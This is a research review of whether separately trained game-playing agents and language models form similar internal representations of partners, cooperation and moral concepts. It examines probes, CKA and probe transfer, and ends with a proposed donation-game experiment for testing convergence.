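The comparison between conditions is more informative, since all three involve trained networks, but it doesn't isolate memory completely. The agents that directed their partners chose when to change the partner's job, while in the non-influential condition the partner changed jobs halfway through. The agents therefore saw different games, which may explain some of the gap between them.

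Some evidence suggests that the agents act on this information. Partners directed by agents from the full condition spent more time on the job they did faster, and these teams made more soup than teams led by single-partner agents or by agents without memory. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production picked up again after the change, and the agent's hidden states moved towards those recorded in games with the new kind of partner. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not edit the hidden state to see whether the agent would then assign a different job.

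Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own square and what they were holding, with partners that differed in how often they acted at random. These blind agents delivered 9.43 soups per game on average, against 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents model their partners. The scores show that memory and varied training help, but not what the agents remember. An agent might remember only how long the last soup took, which in this kitchen would be a good proxy for the partner's competence.

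Each of the five layouts had its own agent, so the study shows that a partner's speed becomes decodable in several separately trained networks. But each network had its own probes, and the researchers did not test one agent's probes on another. They trained five seeds for each layout, so they could have compared runs within a layout, but they kept only the run with the highest reward to avoid runs that had learned poorly.

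That choice suits a study of what a capable agent can learn, but it doesn't show how often training produces a code for speed. The result also depended on careful tuning of the agent's own speed. A faster agent settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, and a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy.

Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could start an agent's memory from the final hidden state of an earlier game, to test whether partner representations can move between agents and tasks. Moving a hidden state between separately trained agents would probably require a linear map to translate it, as it did for the car-racing agents' encoders.

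### A neuron that marks an expert's presence

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by a team at DeepMind, describes agents that move through a simulated landscape and earn rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which they have to discover. An expert that knows the order may be present for part of the game. The best agent learned to follow the expert and to repeat the route after the expert had left. In 1,000 trials, it always went round the spheres in the direction the expert had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned the same reward.

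The agent must therefore remember something about what the expert did. The researchers looked instead for a signal that the expert was currently present. They recorded the 512 numbers in the agent's memory, one per neuron, over 200 games and trained a classifier to predict whether the expert was there. The classifier learned how much weight to give each neuron, and in two of the three agents tested, a few "social neurons" received more than 90 percent of the weight.

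The third agent had no social neurons, and the classifier did poorly on it. Unlike the other two agents, it was trained without an extra objective of predicting the other player's position. The social neurons may therefore depend heavily on that objective. The third agent also never learned the task, so it may have lacked a signal for the expert because it had no use for one.

The paper reports results from ten initialisation seeds and describes a consensus across runs about which neurons are social. These were almost certainly ten runs of the classifier, not ten agents. The appendix describes loading a trained agent and then training a new classifier on its memory. Such a consensus also makes sense only within one agent, because the 40th neuron in one network does not correspond to the 40th in another.

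The researchers then replaced the social neurons' activity with random values, and in a second test replaced the activity of all the other neurons instead. Both tests measured the classifier's accuracy, so they show that the classifier relies on the social neurons, but not whether the agent does too.

The two agents with social neurons were trained separately, on different ranges of tasks, which is slight evidence that separate training runs can produce the same kind of signal. But presence is a weak test of convergence because it has only two cases, present and absent. A code for two cases contains only one distance, so any two codes for presence alone have the same geometry up to scale. A record of contributions distinguishes many more cases, which agents can arrange in different ways.

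### Activity that two players share

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of both mice in a pair at once as they interacted freely, then applied the same analysis to pairs of artificial agents.

Let *X* hold one animal's activity, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* hold the other's. After standardising each column, the researchers decompose the product of the two tables:

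$$X^\top Y = W_X\, \Delta\, W_Y^\top.$$

The first columns of $W_X$ and $W_Y$ give one direction in each brain, chosen so that activity along the two directions varies together as much as possible. The next columns give a second pair of directions, at right angles to the first, and so on. Δ contains the strength of the relationship between the directions in each pair. A pair counts as shared if its relationship is stronger than almost all of those found after shifting one recording in time.

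While the mice interacted, the shared directions accounted for about 30 percent of the variance in GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other neurons, and about 5 percent in glutamatergic neurons, which excite them. When a divider separated the mice, neither type of neuron had any significant shared directions.

The artificial agents moved on a 10 × 10 grid. The explorer earned reward for reaching new squares, and the chaser tried to block it by colliding with it. Each was a recurrent network with 256 units, and they shared no weights. Trained pairs had significantly more shared directions in their activity than pairs trained without rewards for interacting, even when the agents in the second group could see each other. Removing the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's activity reduced collisions, while removing a similar amount of other variance had no significant effect,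 so the chaser used at least some of the activity along those directions.

Like linear CKA, this analysis starts from the product of two activity tables. But each row here is a moment in a joint game, in which the players are in different positions and each is the other's partner, whereas each row in the comparisons described earlier is an input that both networks receive. The result therefore does not by itself show that the two agents have a common code.

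The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two agents play a donation game in which their moves are unrelated, and each agent stores one number, either its own last move or its partner's. An experimenter correlates the two numbers during the joint game, then replays the same histories to both agents, with both in the same player's position.

| Agent 1 stores | Agent 2 stores | Correlation during the joint game | CKA on replayed histories |
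|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner's last move | Its own last move | 1 | 0 |
| Its partner's last move | Its partner's last move | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, both agents hold agent 2's last move, so their activity matches perfectly, even though agent 1 is tracking its partner and agent 2 is tracking itself. In the second row, the agents have the same code, but during the game it refers to different players. So shared activity is neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to represent their partners in the same way.

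As a control, Zhang and colleagues compared mice from different pairs, which had not interacted with each other, and found no correlation above chance. This confirms that the shared activity depends on the interaction. It doesn't suggest that the mice encode social events differently, because they were experiencing different events at any given moment. A test of whether they encode events the same way would have to match the recordings by event, for example by comparing each brain's activity when another mouse approaches.

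Shared activity can still help locate information about a partner. In the GABAergic neurons, the two animals' behaviour explained about 28 percent of the variance in the shared directions, compared with about 13 percent in overall activity. The partner's behaviour accounted for some of this variance independently of the mouse's own movements. In the artificial agents, information about the partner's behaviour was also stronger in the top shared direction.

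Classifiers could also decode from an agent's activity whether its partner was approaching or escaping. They failed on agents trained without social rewards, but this is weak evidence that social rewards matter, because those agents normally received no information about the partner's location.

Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each with a chaser and an explorer, from different seeds. They estimated how much of the activity driving each chaser's actions reflected the explorer's behaviour, after allowing for the chaser's own behaviour. The strength of this signal varied between runs, and chasers with a stronger signal performed better, colliding with the explorer more often. However, equally strong signals can carry different information. For example, one chaser might mainly track the explorer's distance while another tracks its direction.

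Shared directions also appeared in three other tasks, including one called Coins, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins, with one colour belonging to each agent. An agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if it takes a coin of its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. If the partner has picked up *n* coins and the agent has taken *s* coins of the partner's colour, the partner's payoff so far is

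$$n - 2s.$$

In this game, the partner's contribution history is how often it has left the agent's coins alone. Both quantities differ from the agent's own payoff, so an experimenter could look for each separately. The shared-activity analysis does not address whether the agents track either.

### Mice and agents that learn to coordinate

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), from the same university, trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into separate ports at nearly the same time. By the end of training, both mice received water only if they poked within 0.75 seconds of each other, and 76 percent of the pairs did this more often than expected by chance.

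The researchers recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex in 17 pairs of mice. Some neurons tracked the mouse's own position and others tracked its partner's. When an opaque divider replaced the transparent one between the mice, the share of neurons tracking the partner fell by 76 percent, while the share tracking the mouse itself fell by 23 percent. Mice with more partner-tracking neurons cooperated better.

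The artificial version used ten pairs of recurrent agents. Each agent moved in its own half of a grid and had to reach its port within two steps of its partner. The agents received their partner's coordinates as input at every step, so their hidden units carried that information, as expected. A comparison with an earlier phase of training, in which each agent earned reward on its own, is more informative. The researchers shuffled one agent's positions in time and measured how much less of the activity they could then explain, which separated the two agents' influence. Once reward depended on coordination, the partner's position explained more of the variance in the hidden units, and the agent's own position explained less.

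Jiang and colleagues also identified two groups of units related to decisions. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was close to its port and its partner was still far away. "Proceed" units were most active when both were close. Removing the proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73 percent. Removing the hold units barely changed that number, but more pokes were mistimed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. These removals give stronger evidence than a probe alone could, because they link particular units to particular uses of information about a partner.

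In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, the senior author, Weizhe Hong, says that the mice and the agents independently developed similar strategies and neural representations. The similarity is in the kinds of behavior and representation they developed. Both learned to wait for a partner, and both had cells or units related to the partner's position and to the decision to hold or proceed. The researchers looked for the same categories in both systems, which makes resemblances easier to find than differences. Comparing the geometry of the representations would require matched situations for the mice and the agents, and a measure such as RSA.

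The strategies were also only partly alike. The mice approached the divider and interacted before poking. Jiang and colleagues did not expect the agents, which could observe each other directly, to do the same.

The ten pairs of agents were also not fully independent by the end of training. After each pair had learned to cooperate, the researchers moved the agents between partners from game to game so that they would learn to work with others. The agents could then cooperate even with partners they had never met. If their hidden states matched, this could be because the agents had adapted to each other.

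*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same cooperation task, also describes agents with two attention heads, components that select which parts of the input to use. One head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, without any instruction to do so. These agents adapted better to new partners and settings than agents with a single head. If separate runs reliably produced this division, an experimenter would know where in each network to look for information about a partner. The partner heads in different runs could still select different information or pass it on in different forms.

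### Similar play from different designs

Behaviour is easier to compare across designs than hidden states are. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained several kinds of strategy, including lookup tables, finite state machines and neural networks, against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies took the top places in standard tournaments and played in broadly similar ways.

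The strategies played similarly even though they had different kinds of memory. A lookup table maps a list of specific past moves to a next move, while a finite state machine reduces the whole history to one of a fixed number of states. All the strategies trained against the same opponents, which may explain much of the similarity. As with LOLA and POLA, the comparison covers only behaviour.

### What no study has compared

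As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how independently trained agents encode a partner's contribution history, reputation or payoff. Nor does any appear to have applied a probe for a fact about a partner, trained on one reinforcement learning agent, to another. The repeated runs of Ehrlich and colleagues come close in some respects, but those networks only watched others interact.

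So far, researchers have compared separately trained agents by whether they contain a signal about a partner and how strong it is. By these measures, the agents show some agreement. Signals about partners appeared in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, mostly where the agents had a use for them. Separately trained agents would therefore plausibly also encode a partner's contributions if their reward depended on those contributions, but this is an argument by analogy. The studies provide no direct evidence about whether the agents would encode them in the same format.

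These studies provide even less evidence about whether agents represent their partners' welfare. In the kitchen task, both players receive the same reward for each soup, so a probe for the partner's payoff would work on any agent that tracks its own reward. In the nose-poking task, the two players' rewards also largely rise and fall together. An agent can therefore become an excellent partner in either task without distinguishing its partner's welfare from its own success.

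Researchers have already trained some of the networks needed for a first comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained ten chasers from different seeds, and Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five agents for each kitchen before selecting the best. The kitchen agents are more suitable because they trained with frozen partners and never with each other.

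## Do language models represent moral concepts in the same way?

Researchers have looked for moral concepts in language models from many developers, and in one case transferred probes for those concepts from one model to another. This is more than anyone has done with game-playing agents. But language models learn from human writing, so similarities between them are harder to interpret.

### Moving probes for ethical frameworks

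In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including act utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and Kantian deontology, which judges them by duty. Linear probes then predicted this division from the model's hidden state at the end of the step. The table gives the KL divergence between the predicted and actual divisions, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

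| Prediction | Error on Llama | Error on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probe | 0.123 (layer 63) | 0.137 (layer 17) |
| The usual division for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| The other model's probe | 0.182 (layer 41) | 0.182 (layer 5) |
| Equal points for every framework | 0.199 | 0.189 |

The transferred probe's error was higher than that of the receiving model's own probe, by 47.6 percent on Llama and 32.5 percent on Qwen. The transferred probe also did worse than a baseline that ignores the hidden state and always predicts the usual division for the step. It did slightly better than predicting an equal division, but perhaps only because its offset had learned the average division, which is similar in the two models.

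Huang, Kwak and An conclude that model-specific components dominate. They also suggest that Llama's late layers hold more general moral features, because probes lost less performance when transferred from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. But the two transferred probes had the same error, and the percentage losses differ only because Llama's own probe was better than Qwen's. The Llama probe that transferred best also came from layer 5, which is not a late layer.

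The failed transfer is weak evidence about whether the models share moral concepts, because the paper describes no map between their hidden spaces. Both models have hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so a probe for one can run on the other unchanged. But if Qwen's hidden states were an exact copy of Llama's after a random rotation, the geometry would be identical and transfer would still fail, because a probe copied from Llama would typically have a cosine of only about 0.01 with the correct direction in Qwen. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, makes the same point about steering directions and fits a linear map even between a small model and its larger sibling. Fitting such a map requires both models to read the same text, whereas in the failed test each model's hidden states came from its own reasoning.

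### What a map changes

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fit maps between 11 models, including Qwen2.5-72B and a close relative of the Llama model. They tested three directions, which distinguish positive from negative reviews, correct from incorrect answers, and harmful from harmless requests. The last is the closest to a moral concept, and adding it to a model's hidden states makes the model refuse harmless requests.

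| Texts used to fit the map | Share of refusal effect kept | Share of accuracy gain kept (TruthfulQA) | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled texts like those tested | 102% | 98% | 89.6% |

The receiving models' own directions classified 89.5 percent of reviews correctly. Random directions produced almost no refusals. A transfer can therefore fail just because the map was trained without relevant text, and this could affect moral probes just as much.

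The near-perfect scores in the bottom row partly result from how the map is fitted, though Armstrong and colleagues treat the transfer of refusal as evidence that the models share a mechanism. Each direction is a difference between two averages, such as the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. If the map is fitted to data that include both kinds of request, and a linear function of the first model's hidden states distinguishes them exactly, then a least-squares map has errors that average to zero within each kind. It therefore sends each of the first model's averages to the second model's average for the same kind, so the difference between the averages transfers too, however the second model encodes harm. The penalised fit in the paper should behave similarly.

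The middle row is better evidence, because the researchers did not choose those questions to contrast harmful with harmless requests. But developers train many models to refuse similar requests, which could explain part of the 54 percent. Less encouragingly, Armstrong and colleagues report that Syed mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families in 2026, and that random directions changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one.

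### The geometry of moral probes

Other researchers have compared how moral concepts relate to one another inside each model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic, then compared the directions of the six probes.

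The models were the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks. The average cosine between two foundations' directions was 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, 0.19 to 0.24 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE. The foundations' directions are therefore distinct but partly aligned in all three models. Training produced this pattern, since the average in the 1-billion-parameter model was only 0.06 before training.

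The part the moral probes share might have nothing to do with morality. Any six probes that contrast striking sentences with bland ones could share a direction for "striking". Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated this problem with probes for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). When the probes were all trained against one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine was 0.53. In a fairer comparison, each non-moral sentence had its own neutral partner, as the moral sentences had, and the average cosine in the smallest model was 0.013, against about 0.26 for the moral probes.

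This rules out a general contrast with neutral text, but the shared direction could still have two other explanations. It could reflect emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two. It could also reflect a shared subject, since the six foundations are all branches of morality while the comparison concepts were unrelated to one another, and probes for six kinds of illness might share a direction for the same reason.

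The directions also depend on the wording of the sentences. In the larger OLMo-2, directions for the same moral foundation computed from two independent sets of sentences had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations computed from the same set averaged 0.41, though at another layer. The second set had five examples per foundation, which makes its directions noisy, but a "care" direction may still depend as much on who wrote the examples as on the concept of care.

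Finding the same pattern of cosines in two models would be weaker evidence of shared representations than successfully transferring a probe between them. Suppose every pair of foundations had a cosine of exactly 0.26 in both models. Swapping the labels "care" and "sanctity" in one model would not change its table of cosines, so the table could not show that one model's care corresponds to the other's. Six non-moral concepts, such as kinds of illness, could also produce the same table. To succeed, a care probe transferred through a map fitted without moral labels would have to pick out care rather than sanctity in the second model. Reblitz-Richardson did not transfer any probes between models.

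All three models also came from one laboratory and learned from comparable text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covered four model families from several developers. In all seven models that had received only pretraining, the study found a direction for each of five moral foundations that separated posts about that foundation from other posts. The direction only had to rank a random post about the foundation above a random other post more than 55% of the time, a low threshold given that guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

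Further training by the developers then made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along the directions shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 cases, so the directions influence what each model writes. But Yu and colleagues built each model's directions separately, so the result doesn't show that the models share a format.

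### Do similar models treat each other differently?

Models that represent text similarly may also work together more easily. Potter, Eisape and colleagues tested this in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), using 23 models in all 276 pairings, including each model with itself. They measured similarity with CKA on general, mathematical and truthfulness texts, then had the pairs play four games and do four creative tasks.

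One game closely resembles the donation game. Two players put money into a pot, which grows by 30 percent and is divided equally, so each dollar contributed costs the giver 35 cents and brings the partner 65. Pairs that were more similar ended with more money. In a game of guessing the partner's secret word, the most similar pairs were predicted to guess right about 66 percent more often than the least similar. More similar pairs also produced less varied creative work.

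The link remained after controls for model family, size, general ability and whether the two models were identical. It was strongest for similarity in the early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared understanding of words matters most. None of the texts concerned a partner's record or welfare, so the result doesn't show that cooperative pairs represent each other in similar ways.

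Similarity could also be a proxy for something else, such as overlap in training data, which Potter and colleagues note has no direct measure. But it can't be a simple proxy for that overlap, because the least similar pair was two sizes of Gemma 3, which presumably learned from much of the same data.

### The shared-text problem

Language models are trained on overlapping text, which is the main obstacle to treating agreement between them as evidence for natural abstractions. Two models from different companies have separate weights, but both learned from what people have written about kindness, cheating and betrayal. They could agree on a moral category because human writers already use it, even if no other kind of learner would form it.

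Language models can develop similar representations without reading the same documents. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan et al., 2026) compared models that had each learned from a single language, with no training text in common. On translated sentences, the average CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, was 0.78 across 36 pairs of languages, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. A single rotation mapped one model's hidden states onto another's. Inserting an English model's rotated state into a German model usually changed the German model's answer about a capital city to the one encoded in the English model's state.

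This makes it less likely that models agree only because they memorised the same phrases. But people wrote all the text, and speakers of different languages share instincts, institutions and translated books, which could also explain the agreement. Agreement was also lower for languages with less similar grammar, so part of it reflects grammar. Zhou and colleagues did not test moral concepts, which may vary more between cultures than the locations of capitals do.

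A good reply to the shared-text objection is that human text is itself evidence about the world. The people who wrote it had been helped, robbed and injured, and had seen what happened next. Representing the events behind the words should help a model predict their writing. The neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models suggests that text carries some of the structure present in images.

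The reply is strongest for facts that don't depend on anyone's moral outlook, such as who was hurt and who gave what to whom. It is weaker for how people group those facts. A report of an injury is evidence of the injury, but classifying it with insults and neglect under "care" may come from human psychology. Sanctity is harder still, because an act that one group thinks defiles a shrine can mean nothing to another.

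Agreement between text-trained models can't distinguish between these possibilities. The models all learn from human writing, so adding more of them doesn't add new kinds of learner to the comparison. They can show that a concept is recoverable from human writing, but not whether a learner without that writing would form it.

### What would agents without language add?

An agent that learns a donation game from scratch sees only moves and payoffs. If many such agents represented a partner's losses in the same way, the similarity could not come from human moral vocabulary, though it could still come from assumptions the designers built into the game. No published study appears to have looked for moral concepts in agents trained without language.

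But very little of morality fits into such a game. The agent can learn that its partner lost a point, but not that the partner was humiliated or betrayed. In a two-player donation game, the partner's welfare roughly corresponds to care and the balance of favours to fairness, but nothing corresponds to authority or sanctity. If a gift takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient, welfare is 3*g* − *k* and balance is *g* − *k*, as defined earlier. When the two players' gift counts vary equally and independently, welfare and balance have a correlation of 0.89, so even these two concepts are hard to tell apart.

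Even if agents agreed on 3*g* − *k*, that would not show that they agree on care as people understand it, which also involves intentions, needs and relationships. Designers could add promises, accidents or ranks to the game, but each addition would introduce a distinction that people already consider morally important.

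## What experiment would test the convergence of social representations?

An experimenter could train many agents from scratch on a repeated game, replay the same histories to all of them, and compare what they remember about the partner. Published studies supply the partners, the learning algorithms, most of the measures and a rule for how many agents to train. Three parts of the design are new, and nobody appears to have tried them: random windfalls that change the players' payoffs, a set of four training conditions, and the transfer of a memory of a partner from one reward-trained agent to another.

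### The game and the partners

The agents play the donation game, in which a gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Their partners follow the design of Weis and colleagues. Each partner has five probabilities of giving, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The experimenter draws all five at random for each 100-round game. Weis and colleagues found that an agent trained only against such partners learns to work out the best response to a new partner within a game. They also had learning agents play each other, but the proposed experiment leaves out those games so that the agents don't influence each other.

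To predict such a partner as well as possible, an agent must count the partner's gifts, grouped by what happened in the previous round, because each gift changes the estimate of one of the probabilities. The number of gifts is therefore a reasonable thing to look for in the agent's internal representations.

The plain donation game can't separate this number from the other quantities of interest. If the agent has given *g* times and its partner *k* times, the agent's own payoff is *R* = 3*k* − *g* and the partner's is *W* = 3*g* − *k*. It follows that

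$$W = 8k - 3R,$$

so two histories with the same contributions and the same reward for the agent always have the same partner welfare. Windfalls remove this constraint. In every round, each player gains or loses a random whole number of points from −5 to 5, and the agent sees both amounts. If the partner's windfalls add up to *u* and the agent's to *v*, then

$$W = 3g - k + u, \qquad R = 3k - g + v.$$

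The agent never sees the partner's total, so it has to work the total out if it needs it.

### Four training conditions

The conditions vary whether the agent has a use for each fact.

| | Agent must infer the partner's strategy | Agent sees the partner's five probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner rarely gives when its total is below zero** | Contributions and welfare both matter | Only welfare matters |
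| **Partner ignores its own total** | Only contributions matter | Neither matters |

The right-hand column adapts a control by Weis and colleagues, who told agents their partner's strategy at the start of the game. The agents still need to remember the last round, but they can't learn anything more about the partner's strategy from a longer record of its gifts. In the top row, the partner gives with probability 0.1 whenever its total is below zero and otherwise follows its strategy. The conditions make a fact useless to the agent but leave it available, as in the non-influential condition of Mon-Williams and colleagues.

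The separation isn't perfect. When only welfare matters, the agent must still notice its partner's gifts, because the partner loses a point with each one. But the agent doesn't have to remember the gift after subtracting the point.

### The agents

The agents are GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. Grant (2025) compared small networks of all three kinds on counting tasks in *Model Alignment Search*. The sizes used there also suit this design, with 128 dimensions for the GRU and the transformer and 64 for each of the LSTM's two memory vectors.

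Half the agents learn with A2C and half with PPI, the two algorithms that Weis and colleagues used. A2C adjusts the policy according to reward. PPI trains a network to predict the coming moves, observations and rewards, then favours moves that the network predicts will lead to high reward. PPI training therefore encourages an agent to track anything that helps prediction, even if it makes no difference to the agent's choices. If A2C and PPI agents form similar memories of their partners, the similarity is less likely to depend on one learning objective.

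Three architectures, two algorithms and four conditions give 24 groups. The experimenter analyzes every run, including those that perform poorly, and decides how to classify agents by learned strategy before looking at any hidden states. The experimenter should also retrain one group without weight decay, since a shared penalty on weights can itself make representations more alike.

### The histories

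Every agent receives the same 2,000 scripted histories. For each history, the experimenter draws five quantities independently: the number of rounds (20 to 40), the two players' gifts (5 to 15 each), and the two payoffs (5 to 35 each). The experimenter then sets the windfalls to make up the difference between the gifts and the payoffs. These six histories are examples.

| History | Rounds | Agent's gifts *g* | Partner's gifts *k* | Windfalls to partner *u* | Windfalls to agent *v* | Partner's welfare *W* | Agent's reward *R* | Change from history 1 |
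|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 15 | 20 | 20 | contributions |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | −15 | 0 | 5 | 20 | welfare |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −15 | 20 | 5 | agent's reward |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | elapsed time |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 20 | welfare, by another route |

Comparing histories 3 and 6 tests whether an agent has a concept of welfare. The partner has 5 points in both, but in history 3 it has had bad luck and in history 6 the agent has been less generous. An agent that stores only welfare represents the two histories identically. An agent that stores the two gift counts and the two windfall totals in four separate units places history 6 at a distance of about 7 from history 1 and nearly 17 from history 3. A welfare probe would work perfectly on both agents despite this difference.

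Every history ends with a round in which both players give and neither has a windfall, so differences in the last move can't explain the results. The agents that normally see their partner's probabilities see 0.5 for all five, which makes every sequence of moves equally likely.

Grant took a similar precaution with elapsed time. A transformer can sometimes infer a count from position in the sequence, so Grant trained the transformers on sequences that mixed meaningless items with the ones to be counted.

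### Comparing the memories

The experimenter records each agent's state after the last round, at a layer chosen in advance. Four measures then test different kinds of agreement.

**Representational similarity analysis** compares an agent's distances with the distances that a hypothesis predicts. A simple version fits the squared distance between histories *i* and *j* as

$$\|h_i - h_j\|^2 \approx \beta_0 + \beta_k(\Delta k)^2 + \beta_g(\Delta g)^2 + \beta_W(\Delta W)^2 + \beta_R(\Delta R)^2 + \beta_t(\Delta t)^2,$$

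where each Δ is the difference between the two histories and *t* is the number of rounds. For an agent that stores only welfare, every weight except $\beta_W$ is zero. For the agent with four separate units, $\beta_W$ is 1 but $\beta_k$ and $\beta_g$ are both 11, since the gift counts also enter through the windfalls.

Two agents must each match the prediction closely before we can infer that they match each other. If each agent's list of distances correlates at *r* with the predicted list, the correlation between the two agents' lists is at least 2*r*² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 when *r* is 0.9, but slightly below zero when *r* is 0.7.

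**Calibrated CKA** compares two agents directly. Shi and colleagues show that a debiased version of CKA averages zero over random pairings, however many directions the hidden states use. With 2,000 histories, random scores typically fall within about 0.0007 of zero. Because a score for the whole memory is weak evidence about contributions in particular, the experimenter also averages the states of all histories with the same number of gifts and compares the eleven averages. Chance scores are then much larger, around 0.15 above or below zero, and the experimenter sets the threshold by shuffling.

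**Probe transfer** follows the procedure of Sadeghi and Becker, with a map fitted without labels. The experimenter makes every choice, such as penalty strength, using only GRUs and LSTMs, and keeps the transformers for the final test. The experimenter fits the map and probe on histories in which the partner's gifts are scattered, then tests them on histories in which the gifts come in long runs. For welfare, the probe must also transfer better than probes for similar quantities, such as *g* − *k* + *u*, which would be the partner's welfare if a gift brought only 1 point.

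**Writing one agent's memory into another** tests whether the two agents use the information in the same way. The method descends from *distributed alignment search*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced for single networks. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation that collects information about one variable into a few coordinates, so an experimenter can change only those. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used it to look for a running count inside separate LSTMs and transformers.

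Grant extended the method to pairs of networks by learning one rotation for each. To write agent B's memory into agent A, the experimenter computes

$$\tilde h_A = Q_A^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_A h_A + D\,Q_B h_B\big],$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the rotations, up to a scale factor, and *D* keeps the shared coordinates and sets the others to zero. Grant's networks saw up to 20 items and had to respond once for each, which is close to counting a partner's gifts. The recurrent networks encoded numbers differently on different tasks. Grant trained only two seeds for each task, too few to show how often separate runs agree.

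For example, suppose agent A gives with probability 0.3 after history 1, when its partner has 20 points, and with probability 0.9 after history 3, when its partner has 5 and could fall below zero in the next round. The experimenter replays history 1 to A and history 3 to B, then writes B's memory of welfare into A. If A now gives with probability 0.75, the edit has closed three quarters of the gap between 0.3 and 0.9. Ehrlich and colleagues scored their edits in a similar way, but within one network. If the experimenter instead writes in B's memory of its own reward from history 4, A's choice should not change.

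Grant's rotations are fitted to behaviour, so they could produce the right moves even if the agents' memories are different, as a trained stitch can. The experimenter should therefore first try the map from the probe transfer, which is fitted without the agents' moves. If only Grant's rotations work, the evidence for a shared code is weaker, and weaker still if they also work with an untrained network as the source. In a transformer, the experimenter should judge the edit on the next move alone, because in later rounds the model can attend to the true history again.

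### Checking the measures on known answers

Before analysing the agents, the experimenter should test the measures on cases where the right answer is known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tested its comparison method on transformers trained to carry out chosen programs, with 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Here the experimenter could train some networks to store only the partner's welfare and others to store the gift counts and windfalls separately. The measures should show agreement within the first set and a difference between the two sets.

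Two agents could count as agreeing if their score is closer to the median for networks that store the same facts than to the median for untrained agents. The median is a safer reference than the most extreme pair. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments on image networks, the limit was the largest difference found among pilot pairs, and 93 of 96 pairs passed. With the second-largest difference as the limit, only 52 would have passed.

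### How many agents?

Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable if the data show, with 95 percent confidence, that more than 90 percent of pairs would agree. Suppose the true rate were only 90 percent. The probability that all of 29 independent pairs agree would then be

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047,$$

which is just under 5 percent. With 28 pairs it would be 0.052, so 29 is the smallest number that can ever be enough. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) uses the same reasoning to decide how many times to repeat the fine-tuning of a model. In general, if *N* runs out of *N* succeed, the failure rate is at most $1 - \delta^{1/N}$ with confidence $1 - \delta$.

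Pairs that share agents aren't independent, so each pair must use different agents. Fifty-eight agents can form 1,653 pairs, but one unusual agent would affect 57 of them. Twenty-nine separate pairs require 58 agents in each group, or 1,392 in all. The same agents can also be used to compare architectures, with 29 GRUs paired with LSTMs, the other 29 with transformers, and the remaining LSTMs with the remaining transformers. Shi and colleagues trained 1,392 small image networks in about five hours of total run time, but reinforcement learning agents would probably take much longer.

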